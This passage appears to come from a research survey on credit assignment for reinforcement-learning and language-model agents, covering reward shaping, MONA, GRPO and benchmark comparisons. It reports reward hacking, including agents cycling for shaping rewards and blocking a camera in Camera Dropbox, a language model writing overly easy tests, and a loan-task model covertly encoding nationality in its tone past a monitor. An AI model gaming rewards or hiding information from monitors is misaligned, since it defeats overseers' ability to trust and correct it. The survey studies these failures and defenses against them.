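*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classifies Keys and Chests levels by whether they distinguish the true goal from a proxy that also rewards keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that follows the proxy collects its keys a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours. The original key-to-door task is non-distinguishing in much the same sense, because an agent that maximised only apples could take the key without losing any. The task would be distinguishing if taking the key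 meant collecting fewer apples.

An agent's value estimates are not a reliable guide to its goal. In CoinRun, the value network gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The policy seemed to pursue moving right, while the value network had learned to predict reward at the wall. Similarly, a key-to-door agent might assign a high value to the key even if its policy doesn't seek it.

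Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: one assumes that the agent optimises some reward from a list, and the other that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. For a path τ, the test requires

p(τ | goal-directed) > p(τ | fixed rule)

on average, together with a low reward in the changed environment. In a gridworld, it gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck. Applied to each phase of key-to-door, the test might find purposeful apple gathering in the middle room and aimless movement in the first. But it depends on the choice of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues say that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

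### Repairs that become proxies

Designers often respond to a late reward by adding earlier ones, a practice called *reward shaping*. The novelty bonus that led agents in Montezuma's Revenge to play with moving skulls was one such reward. Skiing has produced similar problems.

Delfosse and colleagues' agents receive the positions of objects and the relations between them, so a person can write extra rewards in those terms. To teach an agent to pass between the flags, the researchers first added a reward based on its horizontal distance from each flag of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could collect this reward at every step without continuing down the slope. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

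The formula in the main text of their paper instead uses the *change* in distance, again with a reward for speed. An agent that stands still then earns nothing from either term. With these added rewards, their agents reached human scores on Skiing, while agents without them and ordinary deep agents did worse than random play. The comparison shows that the added rewards helped, but it isn't evidence that the agents learned to trace the final penalty back to each gate, because those rewards already guided their behavior near the gates.

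In *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a person watched recorded play and marked actions and states as good or bad. A neural network learned to predict those marks, and the agent received an extra reward of 0.2 for each action the network predicted was good and 0.1 for each such state. The agent could then collect these rewards repeatedly by cycling through the same states. To prevent this, *FRESH* added a penalty whenever the screen changed too little from one step to the next. The penalty applies to an agent that stays in place, but not necessarily to one that moves around a larger loop.

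FRESH scored −4,400 on Skiing, about the same as the human expert in that comparison. This is surprising because Xiao and colleagues clipped the game's rewards, which removes the information about missed gates. The agent must have learned about missed gates mostly from the human feedback.

In a rough calculation using the earlier run lengths for Skiing, with clipped rewards and no discounting, a clean run returns −491 and a race past every gate returns −444. If every decision in the clean run earned both kinds of approval, its return would rise to about −344, making it the better choice. But with γ = 0.99, an agent that stopped forever in an approved state would have a discounted return of −70, almost the same as the −69.5 for the approved clean run. The feedback that corrected one proxy therefore left the agent almost no incentive to finish, which may be why the extra penalty was useful.

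Raposo and colleagues trained their Skiing agent on synthetic returns alone, which is safe only if the estimates are right. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee what the estimates mean and doesn't account for how many times a predicted event occurs.

For this game, they trained the estimator in two stages. It first predicted as much of each reward as possible from the current state, then used earlier states to predict the rest. The penalty for elapsed time arrives steadily and should be easy to predict from the current state, so the synthetic returns may have contained little direct penalty for skiing slowly. Discounting could still favour speed, because an agent that reaches the next gate sooner receives its synthetic return sooner.

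Training continues to adjust the estimates using the game's actual rewards, which gives them a protection that a fixed bonus lacks. If an agent kept returning to a state with a falsely high estimate, the estimated contributions would add up to more than the reward at the finish, and training would reduce them. This correction requires the agent to reach the finish, so it might not help with a skier that stopped permanently.

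### What potential-based shaping guarantees

There is a way to add early rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number according to how promising it seems. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it leaves one. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

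Σₜ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Nothing the agent does can change that sum, so the shaping moves the discounted returns of all policies from a given starting state by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact.

Suppose the potential in Skiing is 1 between the flags and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward is then 0.99 for entering the gap, −0.01 for each step of waiting there, and −1 for leaving. The discounted sum of these rewards is zero however long the agent waits. A plain bonus of 1 for every step between the flags would give an agent that never left a discounted total of 100.

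Xiao and colleagues say that potential-based shaping would solve their cycling problem, but that designers usually have to specify the potential in advance, which has limited its use to small environments. Krakovna and colleagues cite the CoastRunners boat as a case where shaping that was not potential-based changed the best policy. OpenAI's account differs slightly, because it describes the targets as the game's normal source of points, not an addition by the researchers. In both accounts, circling earned more reward than finishing.

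The guarantee applies to whatever signal the designer starts with, even a bad one. If the game's rewards are clipped, racing past the gates remains the best policy under potential-based shaping. If discounting makes a distant reward worth less than a small immediate one, shaping preserves that ranking too. FRESH worked on Skiing partly because its feedback was not potential-based and could outweigh the clipped reward. Xiao and colleagues suggest turning that feedback into a potential in future work. This would remove the incentive to cycle, but it would also make racing the best policy again unless the designers stopped clipping the rewards.

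Potential-based shaping is therefore well suited to tasks such as key-to-door, where the failure is purely one of credit assignment. A potential that rises when the agent takes the key and falls when it uses the key would give immediate feedback without making the key a goal in itself. In Keys and Chests, however, a potential that counted every key could mislead an agent during learning. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy for the training reward unchanged, but this doesn't determine which goal a neural network will pursue in mazes it has never seen.

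### When a short horizon is a safeguard

A short horizon has been a defect in the cases so far, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses one deliberately to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. This is when an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

Their simplest environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put two boxes in the hole and collect the reward of 1 twice. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the return, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the limit as 50 steps, so the extra moves subtract at most 0.5. Without discounting, the hack is therefore the best policy.

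Blocking the camera, like taking the key, earns nothing at the time but makes a later reward possible. An agent that can't connect the action to that reward won't learn to block the camera, and improving its credit assignment would teach it to cheat in this way.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, as if γ were 0, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

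r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The overseer's approval replaces the foresight the agent loses. In key-to-door, an overseer who understood the task could approve of taking the key, and the agent could learn to take it without tracing the door's reward back to the key. An overseer who saw no good reason for the agent to block a camera would withhold approval, even without recognising the action as a hack.

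Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two more environments with language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but overly simple tests, which bad code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

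In the other, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the monitor did not catch it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

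In Camera Dropbox, a longer optimisation horizon made hacking more likely. A very short horizon made the agent depend more on the quality of the overseer's judgment. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. At some intermediate horizons, the agent solved the task without hacking, but the suitable range depended on the amount of noise.

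The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. Hacking came back, because summaries that conveyed nationality led to better outcomes and so earned more approval. TVT, synthetic returns and RUDDER also use observed outcomes to reward earlier actions, which is useful when the final reward is right but would strengthen a hack when it is wrong. If one of them worked well in Camera Dropbox, it would presumably reward the agent for blocking the camera.

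The restriction that makes MONA work also keeps the agent from learning good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear, or remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing systems probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

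Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one could make the agent do what was intended much less often. In Heath's analysis of the published Camera Dropbox data, the hacking rate was 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA with perfect approval, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In Heath's own pilot, approval came from a trained classifier. The agent in the best run never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time and failed in other ways the rest of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had little chance to learn the hack. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer would prevent a fully trained agent from hacking.

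## Do the results carry over to realistic long tasks?

Researchers chose or built most of the tasks above for their long delays, so the failures could be specific to those tasks. Researchers can check this by taking an ordinary task that agents learn easily and withholding its rewards until the end. Agents then do much worse, which suggests that the difficulty is general. There is less evidence that a method's success on a small task predicts its success on a large one, and language-model agents learn under conditions that differ from both.

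### Ordinary tasks with late rewards

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) changed three Atari games so that the agent received its whole score when the game ended. This removes only the information about when the points came, so the best policy without discounting stays the same. Four standard agents (A2C, PPO, R2D1 and Agent57) all scored −23 in Tennis, where losing every point gives −24, and 2 in Breakout, about the same as random play. In Ms. Pac-Man they scored between 204 and 2,116.

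These failures show that late rewards slow learning, but they don't show that the agents could never learn the games. Wu and colleagues tested an open-source copy of Agent57, and in one comparison they used its score after a million training steps, far fewer than the original agent needed for Skiing.

Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy in the same experiment. They gave language models each game's manual and asked whether the player should hit each kind of object. The agent then gained or lost 5 points, depending on the answer, whenever it touched one. With these extra rewards, Agent57's score rose from −23 to 0 in Tennis and from 2 to 38 in Breakout. When the games gave their usual rewards at the usual times, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final scores, so the extra rewards seem to have made up for the delay. The exact scores need some caution because Wu and colleagues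 list A2C's score in Breakout with the manual as 14 in one place and −4.5 in another, and the game never subtracts points.

In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) moved all rewards to the end of the episode in gridworlds, a moon-landing game and MuJoCo, a simulator in which agents control jointed bodies. In the gridworlds, the agent gains 20 points for picking up a diamond, loses 100 for stepping into fire and loses 1 for every step. An agent that walks through three fires and then picks up a diamond ends with a return below −280. A plain policy gradient then discourages picking up the diamond as well as walking into the fires. With discounting, it discourages picking up the diamond more than walking into the fires, because that action came closest to the penalty.

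Their method, H-DICE, builds on the hindsight methods described earlier. It weights an action by

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z

where Z is the episode's return and h is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that return. Dividing the two probabilities directly gives erratic numbers. H-DICE instead calculates the ratio as the product of two learned quantities that both stay between 0 and 1.

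H-DICE learned faster than PPO and reached higher returns in the gridworlds, the landing game and two of the four MuJoCo bodies (HalfCheetah and Humanoid). It tied with PPO on the other two, Swimmer and Walker. Its lead was larger when Velu and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps instead of 500 in the landing game, and 100 instead of 50 for HalfCheetah. Longer episodes also add more actions to the final sum, so the longer delay may not be the only reason for the larger lead.

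It is less clear that H-DICE outperformed PPO by crediting the right actions. Velu and colleagues examined a trained agent with a fire on its left and a diamond on its right. For an episode that ended at −100, the directly calculated ratios give stepping left a weight of −99 and stepping right a weight of +302. H-DICE's ratio was 0.139 for both actions, so both get a weight of −86, which in that state reflects the episode's return and not which action the agent took. Its advantage over PPO may have come from steadier updates or from not using a learned value function, but one state in one trained agent is too little evidence to be sure.

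Similarly, RUDDER and synthetic returns had clear successes in small gridworlds but much less consistent results on Atari games. Poor results on small tasks may carry over more reliably than good ones. For example, the version of Velu and colleagues' method that divides the probabilities directly was unstable in the smaller gridworld and also did poorly on the larger tasks.

### One result for every step

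In each turn, a language-model agent writes a response that contains an action, such as a search or a command, and the environment returns a result that becomes part of the agent's input for the next turn. The reward often comes only after the last turn and depends on whether the agent completed the task.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way to train these agents. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt i gets the advantage

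Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the final reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the attempt more or less likely in proportion to Aᵢ.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a shopping task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. If a successful attempt included a pointless search, training reinforces that search as strongly as the correct purchase. If a failed attempt found the right product but then ordered the wrong size, training discourages finding the product too.

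GRPO uses the policy gradient from the corridor example, with the group's average reward as the baseline. Delay alone doesn't weaken the signal, because GRPO doesn't discount the final reward and has no value estimates to pass back step by step. It therefore avoids the instability that high discount factors caused in some Atari agents. But it has the same noise problem as in the corridor, because every idle step also gets credit for the result. The baseline also stays at the average from the start of the task, so steps after the decisive choice still get credit for it.

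*From Reasoning to Agentic* estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, while the corridor formula gives a factor of 199. The survey also cautions that no single multiplier holds for every task, because the noise depends on how the updates at different steps are related. In one experiment it cites, agents trained on whole-episode results began repeating the same actions, a failure the experimenters called the "echo trap".

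An agent also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all end the same way, because every advantage is then zero. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two-thirds of its groups. Better credit assignment within an attempt doesn't help in those groups, just as it doesn't help in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

Two experiments in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, differ on how much success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks and 53.5% of long ones. A method that divides each attempt at intermediate milestones outperformed GRPO by more on longer tasks. In *SERO* (2026), a later group-based method called GraphGPO succeeded on about 90% of both short and long tasks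 in the benchmark's "seen" split, and its success rate fell only on long tasks in the unseen split, to 83.5%. *SERO* counts a task as long if an expert's plan for it has seven or more steps. Even a clear drop at that length would be weak evidence about delays of hundreds of steps, and longer chores may be harder for reasons other than delay.

### Crediting individual turns

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself to estimate which steps mattered. Their method, HCAPO, adds three steps to GRPO:

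1. After a successful attempt, add the final outcome to the model's input for each earlier turn.
2. Calculate the probability that the model, given this outcome, assigns to the action it took.
3. Divide that probability by its average over the attempt. A ratio above 1 raises the action's credit.

The model only scores existing text, so this takes about 8% of the training time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. The trained agents also needed fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 per attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

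The original hindsight theory divides an action's probability when the outcome is known by its probability when the outcome is unknown. Step 3 instead divides the first probability by the average for the attempt. Suppose an agent checks a product's size 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when it knows that the purchase succeeded. The original ratio is 3. Clicking the only "buy" button has a probability of 99% either way, so its original ratio is 1. If the average probability in the attempt is 80%, HCAPO gives the size check a ratio of 0.75 and the click 1.24, which reverses their order. Tan and colleagues set negative corrections to zero in successful attempts, so the check wouldn't lose credit, but it wouldn't get the extra credit it deserves either. HCAPO may therefore favour predictable actions over decisive ones.

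*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which combines credit based on an attempt's overall result with credit from GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares what followed when the agent saw the same observation in different attempts. GACA gives this comparison more weight at turns where the model assigned its response a low probability.

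In GACA's ablations on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the overall result alone led to 85.9% success, and using the comparison alone led to 84.6%. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and GACA's variable mixture reached 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%. Shuffling did not change the weights' values, so the drop came from assigning them to different turns.

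The same experiment shows how much the rest of the training setup matters. GACA's 96.9% is 24 points above the 72.8% that the paper quotes for GRPO. But a version of GACA that used only the overall result, much as GRPO does, scored 13 points above GRPO, so finer credit accounts for at most the remaining 11 points. GACA's results also come from one trained model per setting, tested at its best checkpoint.

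Scores for the 7-billion-parameter model vary between papers in the same way. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 steps in WebShop instead of 15 and quotes a GRPO score above HCAPO's.

| Method | Where the score appears | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tan and colleagues, quoting the GiGPO paper | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO | Huo and colleagues, quoting the GraphGPO paper | 83.3% | 75.0% |
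| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues, quoting the GiGPO paper | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO | GACA's paper, quoting the GiGPO paper | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| EFCA | Huo and colleagues | 96.0% | 78.9% |
| GACA | GACA's paper | 98.2% | 83.6% |

HCAPO does much better than GRPO in Tan and colleagues' own comparison, but its lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs. On WebShop, GiGPO is ahead if its score is 75.2%. Scores on ALFWorld are also close to the maximum, so it can no longer separate the best methods.

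*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method on harder search tasks. When the record of an attempt grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary that cites the turns with the most important evidence. Cited turns in a successful attempt get extra credit. The method then compares citations across attempts. It raises the extra credit further if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and removes it if a failed attempt also cites one.

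This resembles Temporal Value Transport, which tends to credit whatever the agent recalls, a problem that the comparison with failed attempts partly addresses. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

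### Training on longer tasks

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which first appeared in April 2026 and now covers papers up to July, reports that researchers had tested credit assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. Agents that fix software bugs often need 50 to 100 turns or more. Only nine of the 27 agent papers the survey audited reported repeated training runs.

Experiments suggest that allowing longer attempts during training doesn't always help. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained agents with GRPO under different limits on the number of interactions. Higher limits helped on AppWorld, whose tasks can involve several apps, but they lowered scores and made training unstable on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. A higher limit is useful only if the task needs the extra steps; otherwise, they mostly add actions that share the same result.

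*Long-MDR* (2026) gives a similar explanation for starting training with a low limit on tool use and raising it gradually to 75 turns. Early in training, extra turns mainly prolonged attempts that were going to fail. In a run that allowed 75 turns from the start, results on held-out questions got worse during training even as the training loss fell. Starting with a low limit shortens the early learning problem, as does starting Montezuma's Revenge near the end of a demonstration.

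*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that learn command-line tasks from recorded attempts. Agents trained on short records gave up too early, and those trained on the longest ones kept going too long. Training on all the short records and then on half of the long ones produced more reliable agents than training on all the long ones.

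### What makes credit easier or harder

**Prior knowledge** is the largest difference in the agent's favour. An agent in key-to-door doesn't know at first that keys open doors, whereas a language model has learned this in training. The model can often guess from a single attempt which early action caused a result, and HCAPO and Self-Credit both use this ability. But it may wrongly credit an action that sounds useful, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that models may overrate their own steps.

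**Intermediate feedback** helps too. Real environments often respond to an action at once, with an error message or a changed page, even if the reward comes much later. Huo and colleagues' method, EFCA, scores these responses with simple rules. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts as −1, while a message that the agent has opened or picked up something counts as +1. A run of responses without progress adds a further penalty. The method then multiplies the return at each step by

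w = 1 + λC

where C combines these scores and λ sets their influence, with upper and lower limits on w.

This feedback is a proxy for progress. Picking up a useless object earns the same +1 as picking up the right one, so the rule could encourage agents to collect surplus keys, as seen in Keys and Chests. Multiplying the return limits the risk because a return of zero stays at zero, but it also means the method can't identify the good steps in an attempt that returns zero.

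**Uncertain rewards** make credit assignment harder. In the toy tasks, the agent always learns whether the door opened. An assistant may never learn whether a user was satisfied, which leaves no reward for any method to redistribute. People may also disagree about the value of a research plan. If a judge wrongly reverses success and failure in 20% of attempts, the average difference between a good and a bad early choice shrinks to 60% of its true size, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many attempts.

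**The lack of clean resets** is another obstacle. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, and more precise methods must return to the middle of an attempt and try something else. This is easy in a simulator. *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts reset time at seconds to minutes for an agent that uses a browser or a codebase, and websites and other users may have changed in the meantime. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

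Written records can't always replace resets, as an example from the same survey shows. Suppose a hidden switch is set to A or B at random, the agent always happens to press the matching button, and every attempt succeeds. Button A might work at either setting while B works only when the switch is at B, or button B might work at either setting while A works only when the switch is at A. Both cases produce the same record, so an experimenter can't learn which button is better from more data of this kind. They would have to restore the hidden switch and press the other button.

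The difficulty of credit assignment in realistic long tasks depends on the task. A coding agent with good tests and a resettable workspace has prior knowledge, feedback and a clear reward, so it may face an easier credit problem than a maze agent even though it takes more steps. An agent that negotiates a contract over several weeks may have only prior knowledge, without the feedback or the clear reward.

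### Long tasks are not the same as long delays

Language-model agents have become much better at long tasks. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

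These measures show what agents can finish, but not whether training linked an early action to a reward hundreds of steps later, because an agent can learn to complete a long task without solving that problem. If a project takes 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, an agent that gets each step right 96.4% of the time completes about 2.5% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.1% of the time completes about 41%. This small improvement per step greatly raises the final score, and it could come entirely from training on single steps with immediate feedback. The example is only an illustration, since real projects allow some mistakes and corrections.

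An experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) closely fits this arithmetic. A small language model learned four-step tasks perfectly by copying correct actions, so it had no delayed reward to trace. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Given the correct earlier steps, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time on steps five through eight of the eight-step tasks. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time (0.688⁴), close to the observed 25%. Unreliable individual steps caused the failure on longer tasks, though it resembles a credit assignment problem.

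Agents can also succeed on long tasks for reasons other than reward-based training. They may have learned general skills from text or recorded human work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that the same model completes longer tasks when the surrounding program manages its memory, tools and retries better. An overseer can also supply the foresight, as in MONA, where the agent learns only from the approval of its current step.

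The length of a task is a poor guide to its delays. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. It also describes how repeated errors can turn a task of 20 operations into 80. METR measures task length in human working time, which has no fixed relation to the number of steps between a decision and its reward.

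Studies that train agents on long tasks are more relevant, but they still leave the question open. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, which takes about ten times as many turns as typical agent tasks. The agent also improved on four other benchmarks, which is good evidence that skills from long tasks carry over to other long tasks. But the training combined imitation with learning from the final reward, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

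### Evidence that would show transfer

A convincing test would measure whether an agent learned to make one early choice correctly from a late reward. For example, a coding agent could begin each task by choosing between two storage settings, one of which makes the program fail its final test. The settings would have meaningless names, and the better one would depend on a visible feature of the task, so the agent couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The choice would stay visible throughout the task, so forgetting it couldn't explain a failure to learn. The experimenter would record how often the trained agent chose correctly on new tasks, separately from how often it completed them.

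A benchmark should vary the delay and the number of unrelated decisions independently. It could add delay by running a long computation before the final test, and add decisions by assigning unrelated chores. If the account of GRPO above is right, the delay alone should make little difference to GRPO, but the chores should slow its learning. They should have less effect on a method that assigns credit well. If all methods did equally well, the problem would matter less for language models than the toy tasks suggest.

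Each method should also get the same amount of computation, because finer credit assignment uses computation that could instead go to more attempts with GRPO. *From Reasoning to Agentic* found no paper that compares these options systematically, but speculates that more attempts are better for short tasks and finer credit for long ones.

If the workspace could be reset, the experimenter could also rerun tasks with the other setting and compare the true effect of the choice with the credit each method assigned. The experimenter could then run the same methods on key-to-door, with several levels of apple variance, to see whether they rank in the same order on the small task as on the large one.
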